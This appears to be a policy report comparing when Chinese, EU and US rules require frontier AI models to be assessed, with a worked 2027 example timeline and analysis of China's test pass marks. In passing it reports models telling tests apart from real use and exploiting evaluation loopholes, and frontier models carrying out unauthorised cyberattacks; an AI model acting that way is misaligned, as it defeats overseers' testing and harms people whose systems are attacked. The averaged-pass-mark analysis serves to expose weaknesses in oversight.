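# When Frontier AI Models Must Be Assessed: Approval Before Launch, Notice During Training, and Reports at Release

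## The points in a model's life at which a law can require an assessment

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, including answering questions, writing software and, with the right tools, operating a computer. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

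The same survey describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers who already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also reports that several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Governments have therefore begun to ask developers for dangerous-capability assessments, which use testing and analysis to judge whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control over the model.

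Four sets of rules affect when models are assessed. China requires a filing and a security assessment before a service opens to the public. In the European Union, a developer must give notice within two weeks after its model meets a training compute threshold, or after it foresees that the model will, and must assess the model throughout its life. Laws in California, New York and Illinois require a published report by the day of release. The US federal government tests models before release under a voluntary arrangement with developers.

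### How a developer makes a frontier model

Work on a model starts with planning, when developers experiment with designs, training methods and datasets, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the European rules. They also decide how much computing power ("compute") to use for training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer). Compute suits a legal definition because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and an authority can compare it with a fixed threshold, which in the EU is 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

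At the planning stage there is no model to test. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that even when training begins, the model produces only random outputs. An authority can still examine the plan, the developer's security and the training data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports evidence that the selection of training data greatly affects what a system can do and how it tends to behave. An inspector could therefore check in advance whether the developer has filtered out texts that contain dangerous knowledge, but this check would not show what the finished model will be able to do.

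The main training run, which engineers call pre-training, comes next. Training software adjusts the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model, as the model processes billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can save and test copies of the weights along the way, so a law can require an assessment during the run. The results apply only to the copy tested, because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably as training continues. The model also has not yet been trained to follow instructions, so a poor score may mean only that the tester could not get it to use what it had learned.

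For this reason, some rules and company policies provide for repeated, smaller tests instead of a single large one. Under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points that they choose in advance, such as an amount of compute, a date or a stage of development. Company policies can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of the documents in which developers describe how they manage severe risks, quotes one developer's commitment: "We typically repeat evaluations as a frontier AI nears or completes training." The reviewers gave that developer 0% for evaluation frequency because it had not committed to any interval of compute or time.

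After the main run, the developer trains the model further (post-training) on smaller, more specialised data and with rewards for good answers, alternating between training and testing until the model does what its engineers want. They then combine it with other software, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests, or "scaffolding" that lets the model plan, use tools and act over many steps. Safeguards cannot be tested before this stage because they do not yet exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from further training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. A test at the end of the main run can therefore miss much of what the model will do a few months later. A test that leaves out the tools an attacker would have can also miss what the model could do. The developer that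 scored 0% for frequency does better on this point, as it says that it tests a version prepared with the tools and scaffolding that a particular threat actor might use.

Developers often use a model internally before releasing it. Their staff use it for coding or research while nobody outside has access. They can watch how it behaves in long, real tasks, which no test reproduces, but they learn little about what millions of strangers would try to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models in internal use among those the public and policymakers know least about.

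A developer may also let a government body or another outside party examine the model before release, which is called pre-release testing. The model is nearly complete by then, and the testers can bring expertise that the developer lacks. But performance in tests does not reliably predict performance or risk in the world, a problem the survey calls the "evaluation gap". It has also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

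Release means making the model available to people outside the developer. US state laws use the word "deploy" and the EU uses "place on the market". A release can happen in stages. For example, R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to approved security partners. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can more easily remove the safeguards. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access can still withdraw or change the model, and can gather evidence from actual use, including incidents that testers did not anticipate.

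Developers keep changing a model after release by training it further, linking it to databases of recent facts and giving it new tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could cause catastrophe, notes that a deployment may gain tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which makes the earlier findings incomplete. This raises the awkward question for lawmakers of when an updated model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), everything the original developer does to the model afterwards belongs to the same lifecycle, and only an outside company that modifies the model with more than a third of the original compute becomes the provider of a new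 one.

In practice these stages overlap. Developers use early copies of a model internally while training continues, and they may test the next version before releasing the previous one. A law that names a stage needs to define it by a date, a quantity or an act that somebody can check.

### Doing, showing and approving

Debates about "mandatory testing" often run together three separate questions: when the developer must do the assessment, when and to whom it must show the results, and whether anyone must agree before it takes the next step. A law can settle any one of these and leave the others open. For example, a duty to publish a report by the day of release sets a deadline for showing the results. The testing must be finished by then, but it may have been done three days or three months earlier, and the duty gives nobody the power to block the release.

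There are reasons to require an assessment without giving the government power to block the model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may entrench bad policies and governments that wait may leave society exposed. The report argues that California's law eases the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the grounds for it, and public bodies get power to check the claims. Whether this is enough depends on whether anyone can act on the evidence in time.

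Under pre-launch approval, an authority must accept a filing before a service opens. Under a notification rule, the developer only tells an authority that a model exists or is coming, and needs no permission. Between the two is the release condition, a legal rule that forbids release until the model meets a stated safety requirement but does not necessarily give an official the decision. The EU Code contains a condition of roughly this kind for the companies that sign it. Developers send the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before release, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, and should release the model only when all the systemic risks (the EU's term for the gravest, large-scale ones) are at acceptable levels. Each developer decides for itself what is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees a safeguard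 in the requirement that developers set their criteria beforehand, because they then cannot loosen them when a launch is near.

Proposals in the US Congress differ on who tests models, when they do so, and whether a model needs approval. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before both internal and external use, while the MONITOR Act would leave testing to independent organisations but require approval before release. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models for 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A draft that Anthropic has shared with Congress would require testing and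 public reports but not approval. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Assessment may also be voluntary in law but not in practice, if companies expect consequences for declining. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for voluntary government access to new models and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues likewise write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Outsiders have had trouble judging how voluntary the system is because the White House finalised its testing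 framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

### Why the moment matters

An early assessment leaves time to fix faults. A developer that finds a problem in the middle of training can change the data or plan stronger safeguards, while one that finds it in the last week must either postpone the launch or release a model it knows is faulty. During a postponement, rivals keep releasing models. Google, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek all released open-weight models within roughly three weeks in April 2026, R&D World notes. Users also have to wait, including people who defend computers against attack. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with the help of Claude Mythos. These drawbacks help explain the pressure for short reviews, but haste has drawbacks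 too. Commenting on a Pentagon rule that requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release, War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* warns that operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped.

A test that comes too early examines a weaker model than the one people will use, and no single test covers what the developer adds later. A test required only at release comes too late to prevent earlier harm. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, and a model can do this before release if it has a connection to other people's computers and enough freedom to use it. The case for repeated assessment is that no single date meets all of these concerns. The main objection is that every additional checkpoint takes time and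 skilled staff.

### An example model with dates in 2027

An invented model with fixed dates makes the rules easier to compare. Its developer has annual revenue of more than $500 million, which matters because some American rules and proposals reserve duties for the largest companies. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, builds on a framework that would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. On 1 February 2027 the developer approves a plan to train the model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. The main run lasts 92 days, from 1 March to 31 May.

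If the computers work at a steady rate, they perform 10^26 ÷ 92, or about 1.09 × 10^24, operations a day. The run then reaches the EU threshold after 10^25 ÷ (1.09 × 10^24) ≈ 9.2 days, on about 10 March. In real runs, chips fail and engineers restart the work, so the date could move by some days. Further training after 31 May brings the total slightly above 10^26 FLOP.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Days until release |
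|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The developer approves the compute plan | 212 |
| 1 March | The main training run starts | 184 |
| About 10 March | The run passes 10^25 FLOP | 175 |
| 31 May | The main training run ends | 93 |
| 15 June | Internal use starts | 78 |
| 1 September | Planned public release | 0 |

The compute threshold thus comes almost six months before the public sees the model, when the run is only a tenth complete and a test would reveal little about the final product. The developer's staff have the model for 78 days before anyone else does. The plan sets no date for outside testing. For outside testers to see a nearly finished model, either they have to work during those 78 days, alongside the developer's further training and its own checks, or the developer has to delay the release.

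## China: filing and security assessment before a public launch

China's main duty applies when a company opens a service to the public. It does not depend on compute, so a small model behind a popular chat application can need a filing, while a very large model used only inside the company needs none. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the governing Interim Measures with six other government bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Under Article 2, they cover the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, according to the English translation reproduced in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies.

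Article 17 applies to services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this official phrase, which refers to services through which people could spread opinions or organise. A provider of such a service must carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file its algorithm under separate rules on recommendation algorithms. The Measures do not set a date for the assessment or state that a provider must wait for an answer before launching. Under Article 23, providers must obtain a permit where another law requires one, which suggests that the drafters did not consider the Article 17 filing a permit.

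### How a filing came to work as an approval

Article 6 of the April 2023 draft of the Measures required providers to apply to the Cyberspace Administration for a security assessment before they offered a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text limited this duty to services that can influence public opinion, and it dropped the word "before". It also left some doubt about who does the assessing. In the Library's summary, providers "apply" for an assessment, but in the Chinese sentence that Xie and Zhao (解 and 赵, 2023) quote in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, they carry one out. Xie and Zhao, writing for the law firm Han Kun, treat the assessment and the algorithm filing together as the core regulatory requirements for generative AI.

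The algorithm rules let a company launch before it files. In force since March 2022, they cover news feeds, short-video recommendations, search rankings and shopping suggestions, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou (解, 任 and 周, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey of Chinese AI regulation from the same firm. Article 24 requires a provider to submit its details within ten working days of starting the service. Officials then have thirty working days to issue a filing number if the papers are complete. The filing is a notification because the service is already running by then.

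Generative AI services must go through a further filing. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in the practice guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing", in which the provider files its algorithm with the central Cyberspace Administration and the generative AI service with the provincial office. Article 17 names only the algorithm filing. The service filing grew around the security assessment, because the provider has to submit its assessment report and officials have to accept it. Companies must register large language models and generative AI services before making them available to the public, according to the news report *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), which describes what Apple received for its iPhone service in July 2026 as "regulatory approval".

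Article 21 of the Measures allows regulators to order a provider without a number to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a breach or if the breach is serious. Article 20 provides for technical measures against services that reach mainland users from abroad and break the rules. Companies that control access to users have also enforced regulators' demands. Xie and Zhao report that on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app-store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. It said the apps lacked the licences they needed under earlier rules on AI-generated media.

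China's industry ministry renewed the network-access certificates of several iPhone models on 29 September 2026, and the new certificates listed the filing numbers of the AI services on the phones, according to *蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news service etnet.

### The procedure, step by step

The provider starts with its own assessment, which follows TC260-003, a technical document that the national cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) reproduces it in English. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It records "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" for every provision and attaches evidence. If it does the work in-house, the company's legal representative, the head of the whole assessment and the head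 of its legal part sign the report. One person may sign in two of these roles.

A failed item does not automatically end the process. The provider must explain why it failed and how it plans to meet the requirement later, and the report then concludes that the service meets the requirements "partially". TC260-003 does not specify whether a partial result is good enough for a filing, so officials decide.

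The provider then submits its documents to the provincial Cyberspace Administration, where officials review them and can test the service. Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to explain their training data, models and algorithms to inspectors and to give them technical help. It also requires confidentiality from anyone who takes part in a security assessment, which suggests that the drafters expected outsiders to be involved. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which succeeded TC260-003, reads much like instructions for an outside assessor. In CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the assessor opens the service, enters test questions, randomly samples at least 10% of certain records and interviews the employee responsible for intellectual property.

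The national Cyberspace Administration completes the filing. The service receives a number such as ZheJiang-TongYiQianWen-20230901, which combines a province, a product (here Alibaba's Qwen assistant) and what appears to be a date. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed filing. A live product must show the model's name and filing number prominently or on its details page.

An app that calls a model already on the list needs only a registration with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration says this covers apps or functions that directly use a filed model's capabilities through a programming interface "or other means". A small company therefore does not have to repeat tests that the model's developer has done, but the national regulator also does not look again when somebody gives the model new tools or lets it act over many steps.

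### The tests and their pass marks

The 2025 standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, uses the same question banks and pass marks as TC260-003. Its minimum figures are as follows.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the model's answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% free of listed risks | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused | 15 |
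| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused | 15 |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |

Under the 2025 standard, assessors check the model's answers once by hand and once with keyword lists or classification software, and at least 90% must pass each check. They also run software over at least 10% of the training data, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. The bank of questions that the model should answer tests for excessive caution. It must include questions about China's political system, history, geography and ethnic groups, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse anything that touches on politics.

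The 90% mark is an average over all the listed risks. The first bank must hold at least 50 questions on each of 17 types of political, violent, false or discriminatory content, and at least 20 on each of 14 other types. Suppose a bank of 2,000 has exactly 50 questions on incitement to separatism. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. If the model answers all 25 unacceptably and every other question acceptably, it scores 97.5% and passes. With four types of this size, the sample will contain about 100 questions on average, so the model could fail all of them and still reach 90%.

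The refusal test would not necessarily catch the problem either. If 20 questions in a bank of 500 concern one type, a sample of 300 contains about 12 of them. A model that wrongly answered all 12 but refused the other 288 would have a refusal rate of 96%, one point above the pass mark. A provincial official who noticed the pattern could still object, but calculating the refusal rate does not require anyone to look for it.

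The rules on training data apply long before a launch. A provider must sample a data source before collecting from it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the standard's term for material that carries the listed content risks. The provider must sample the data again after collection and filter all of it before training. The provider does these checks itself, and outsiders see only the records, months later.

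### What the tests leave out

The 31 types of risk fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to overthrow the state, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as the theft of trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance. The list does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

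A provider could bring some of this in through the catch-all entry for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", and might well add a question about how to make a poison to the refusal bank. But a refusal test measures only how the model responds to plain requests, so a model could score 100% and still be very useful to an attacker who gets around the refusals.

The 2024 document mentions these dangers in its general provisions. Under AGORA's text, providers should be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and should pay attention to its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But this passage is in Chapter 4, and the compulsory part of the assessment covers only Chapters 5 to 8. The passage had no accompanying question bank or pass mark, and the 2025 standard omits it.

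The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which Chinese cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025 under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, lists loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks of AI. But the framework is only guidance and adds no test that a service must pass before its public launch.

China's newest binding rules, which cover services that imitate human interaction, took effect in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest of AI news from the law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所). They concern how a service behaves towards its users and do not cover weapons or cyberattack. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026, in "ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom", that both companies were switching off such features before the rules took effect. One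 service that imitates human interaction completed a national filing in September or October.

### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The Cyberspace Administration (国家网信办) reported on 20 November 2026 that 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally by 31 October (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). The earlier totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024) and *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

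| Date | Services with a national filing | Apps with a local registration |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

New national filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 66 a month in September and October 2026. ABC Color cautions that the registry counts services, so the totals do not equal the number of models or companies. Most of these services are probably far from the frontier. The notices omit how many providers applied, how many were rejected, and how long the rest waited.

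The Interim Measures set no deadline for officials to decide. The only fixed period is the thirty working days in the algorithm rules, which applies to the algorithm filing and starts when the papers are complete. Apple's filing number contains the digits 20250616, and etnet dates the completion of its filing to 8 July 2026. If the digits record the day the application entered the system, the procedure took 387 days. This is one foreign company's case and may not be typical, but it does not suggest that thirty working days is a reliable guide.

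### Model updates

Article 17 requires a provider to modify or cancel its filing when circumstances change, in line with the algorithm rules, which allow ten working days after a change. The 2025 standard calls for a procedure under which the company itself reassesses the model after "important" updates. An assessor checks that a record exists for each one. The standard does not define "important" or require the company to submit the new results or wait for anyone before switching users to the new version.

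Formal changes appear to be rare. In September and October 2026, the registry gained 133 services, and one existing service changed its filing information. The phone certificates of September 2026 still carry the Qwen number that ends in 20230901, although Alibaba has kept releasing new Qwen models since 2023. Alibaba may have reassessed each of them carefully, but the public number would be the same either way. A filing shows the public only that some version of the service satisfied officials on some date.

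A new kind of device seems to count as a new case. Apple filed for phones in July 2026 and registered separately for tablets and laptops in November.

### Publishing a model's weights

The Interim Measures do not mention the publication of weights. Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses generative AI to provide services, "including providing generative AI services through programmable interfaces and other means". A developer that answers users' questions on its own servers fits this definition, whether users reach it through a website or a programming interface. A developer that only uploads weights for others to download generates no content for users. Article 2 also excludes organisations that research and develop generative AI without offering services to the public. Publishing weights alone therefore seems to require no filing, though a regulator could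 argue the opposite by relying on the phrase "other means".

The duty then falls on whoever runs the model as a public service in mainland China. TC260-003 requires a company building its service on someone else's foundation model to use one that has already been filed, and only apps built on a filed model can use the lighter local registration. A developer that wants Chinese commercial users therefore has a good reason to file. It has much less reason to if it mainly wants foreign users, because the Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

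For dangerous capabilities, the timing of a filing matters more than the paperwork, because a filing made when a company opens a chat service comes too late to affect the release of the model's weights. The 2025 standard requires safeguards such as keyword filters and safety logs for models on phones and other devices, but these depend on an official installation. Someone who downloads the weights to a private computer can leave them out.

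### The example model in China

Suppose the developer of the example model also wants to open a chat service in China on 1 September 2027. The generative AI filing would have to be complete by that date, and the algorithm filing would be due in mid-September, two weeks after the launch. The developer could check its training data before the main run starts on 1 March. It could not test answers and refusals until it had a model that follows instructions, some time after the main run ends on 31 May. The table shows the latest date for submitting the papers if the review takes thirty working days, and under two longer durations assumed for illustration. The last column assumes that the developer submits them on 15 July, after six weeks of further training.

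| Length of the review | Papers due for a launch on 1 September | Launch if the papers go in on 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 30 working days | 21 July | 1 September, as planned |
| 90 days | 3 June | 13 October |
| 180 days | 5 March | 11 January 2028 |

If the review takes thirty working days, the developer can keep to its plan. If it takes 90 days, keeping to the plan would mean submitting three days after the main run ends, before the developer has done much of the further training or built its safeguards. If it takes 180 days, the developer would have to submit on the fifth day of the main run, when there is nothing worth testing. The developer could instead accept the delay. It could also file an early version and improve it later under the update rules, but officials would then test a weaker model than the one the public ends up using. In any of these cases, its staff could use the model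 internally from 15 June.

### Arguments for and against the system

The system lets officials catch faults before they reach a large public. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by the end of June 2026, according to official figures that ABC Color cites. The filing also puts every provider in contact with a regulator that can ask about its training data, which voluntary testing cannot guarantee.

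In *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, a policy brief for a research centre at Tsinghua University, Jia (贾), an associate professor of public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, defends the 2024 document as a starting point. Jia concedes that it is not binding and that its effect depends on how regulators, developers and testing agencies use it. But Jia argues that it matters because a national body set out for the first time what an algorithm assessment should examine and by what criteria, so that officials could gain experience and improve the requirements. The 2025 standard partly supports this view, since it spells out how to check almost every provision. On dangerous capabilities, however, the requirements have moved in the opposite direction.

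Critics have focused on the legal basis. *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (Liu 刘, 2025), an article on the algorithm filing by a law student in Chongqing, finds that lawyers disagree about what kind of administrative act a filing is, that the scope of what a provider must submit is unclear, and that the system lacks a way to disclose information to the public. Liu proposes treating the filing as a plain record of facts, without the effect of a permission. That would suit the algorithm rules well enough but would fit poorly with the generative AI filing, because a company's launch depends on it. The lack of disclosure also matters more for the generative AI filing, since without published test results or refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews catch serious faults or only cause delay.

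CSET's translators doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China's AI industry. This concern is strongest for updates, because companies reassess their own models and a rival may ship a new version the following week. A company that has waited months for a filing number will also want to make as many changes as possible without applying for another.

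Oversight continues after launch. Providers must monitor their services, stop illegal output, retrain the model where necessary, report to the authorities and refresh their test questions at least once a month. The Cyberspace Administration also runs campaigns against products already in use. In the first phase of one campaign, it took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, Merits & Tree reported in July 2026. These products may have broken many different rules, but since filed services and registered apps together came to only 1,843 at the end of August, many must have reached the public without their own filing or registration.

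## The European Union: notice within two weeks and assessment throughout the model's life

In the EU, a developer may have to notify the authorities about a model before the model is finished. The duty depends on training compute, so it applies to very large models that China's rules don't cover until someone uses them in a public service. The EU issues no filing number, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply after giving notice. The later steps are to assess and reduce the model's risks. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires these steps without giving a date, and the Code of Practice, which companies may sign, sets the dates.

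### When the two weeks begin

Article 52 of the Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, of a model with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The two weeks start when the model has these capabilities or when "it becomes known" that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, an online copy of the provision with amendments up to July 2026.

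The Act presumes such capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission also treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose. It concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do.

The guidelines give two ways to estimate training compute, and a developer has the numbers for both before training starts. The first uses the hardware. The example model's main run lasts 92 days, or about 7.95 million seconds. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second (a round figure for illustration), the developer needs 10^26 ÷ (7.95 × 10^6 × 10^15), or about 12,600 chips. With a tenth as many chips, the run would only just reach the threshold. The second uses the model's design, because compute is typically proportional to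 the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. Under a common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token (a word or part of a word), a model with 10^12 weights and 1.7 × 10^13 tokens of training data needs about 10^26 FLOP.

According to Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so a developer can know before training ends that its model will meet the threshold. The Act does not specify which event in a company counts as knowing. The possible dates for the example model are listed below.

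| Event that starts the two weeks | Date in 2027 | Notice due |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approves the compute plan | 1 February | 15 February |
| The main run starts | 1 March | 15 March |
| The run passes 10^25 FLOP | About 10 March | About 24 March |

The two weeks seem most naturally to start when the plan is approved, since the developer has by then decided to use ten times the threshold. A company might reply that plans change and that it was not certain until the run was under way. Even then, the notice would come at least two months before the main run ends. The timing is less clear for a model that starts below the threshold. If a developer plans a main run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides on further training of 2 × 10^24, the total crosses the threshold, and the two weeks start when the developer knows that it will.

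Developers' one argument against any duty at this stage is that a model in training is not yet a general-purpose model, because the Act's definition leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". But the phrase "it becomes known that it will be met" would then have almost no purpose, because a developer that releases a model already knows how much compute it used. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's lifecycle from the start of the main training run. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A company that relied on the exclusion would be taking a considerable legal risk.

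### What the notice contains

The developer must send the information that shows the model meets the condition. For a model that crosses the compute threshold, this is the estimated compute and the method used to calculate it, according to PPC Land. Article 52 does not require test results, and the developer of the example model could not have any on 15 February 2027.

Article 52 lets the developer argue in its notice that its model, despite its size, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds that the arguments are not well enough supported, it rejects them and the model counts as one with systemic risk. Such arguments are hard to support in a notice sent before the main training run. By then the developer can cite an unusual design or narrow training data, but it cannot yet show what the model is unable to do.

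Article 52 does not require the developer to stop training or delay release while the Commission considers the notice, and the Commission has no deadline for a reply. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, notices go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which has practical guidance for developers. For the example model, a notice on 15 February reaches the AI Office 198 days before release. The office can use that time to prepare questions and talk to the company, but it learns little from the notice beyond the model's size.

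If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has notified, it may designate the model as such. It may also designate a model on its own initiative, or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria in an annex to the Act. This allows it to cover models that become very capable with less compute. The developer may ask for a reassessment six months after designation if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Article 52 sets no date for adding a model to the list, so outsiders may not hear of a notified model until its release.

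### Duties without a release date

Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The developer must also assess and reduce risks that may come from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). It must report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

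artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the date from which these duties apply, 2 August 2025, but the provision does not tie them to any stage of a particular model's life. Because it mentions development, they can begin early. On the Commission's reading of the lifecycle, they would apply to the example model from 1 March 2027. The provision also has no sentence forbidding release before the developer has finished testing. A company that released a model without any evaluation would almost certainly break the Act, since it could not have assessed the risks of placing the model on the market. A company that ran some tests, released the model and continued testing could argue that it had complied. To prove otherwise, the Commission would have to show that the early tests fell short of the state of the art, which is much harder than pointing to a missed deadline.

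### The Code and its signatories

The Code of Practice provides the missing deadlines. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. The deadlines for frontier models are in one of its three chapters, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

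The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies get if they prove compliance in other ways. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, unofficial online edition).

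### The framework and the tests during training

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company assesses systemic risks, how much risk it accepts and who is responsible. Its management must approve the framework by four weeks after the notice to the Commission or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. The company sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of the approval.

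For the example model, four weeks from 15 February is 15 March, when the main run is two weeks old and has used about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 15% of the planned total. The company therefore has to state its limits before it can know how the finished model will score. This supports CSET's argument that a company cannot simply loosen its criteria when a launch is near. But a company may later update its framework if it records how and why, and the AI Office receives the new version within five business days of its approval. A company could still loosen its criteria in August, but the AI Office would learn of it and could ask why.

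For each risk that the company divides into tiers, the framework must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. These estimates give the AI Office some advance warning about capabilities, which the notice does not provide.

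During training, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points that its framework must describe and justify. Trigger points can be based on training compute, dates, stages of development, the number of people with access, the computing power available when the model runs or the tools the model can use. These tests may be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for rigorous evaluation. If the results are worrying, the company must broaden the assessment or carry out a full one.

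Suppose the developer of the example model tests at the threshold and again each time compute doubles. If compute accumulates at a steady rate, the tests would fall as follows.

| Compute used so far | Share of the main run | Approximate date in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10% | 10 March |
| 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 20% | 19 March |
| 4 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | 6 April |
| 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 80% | 13 May |

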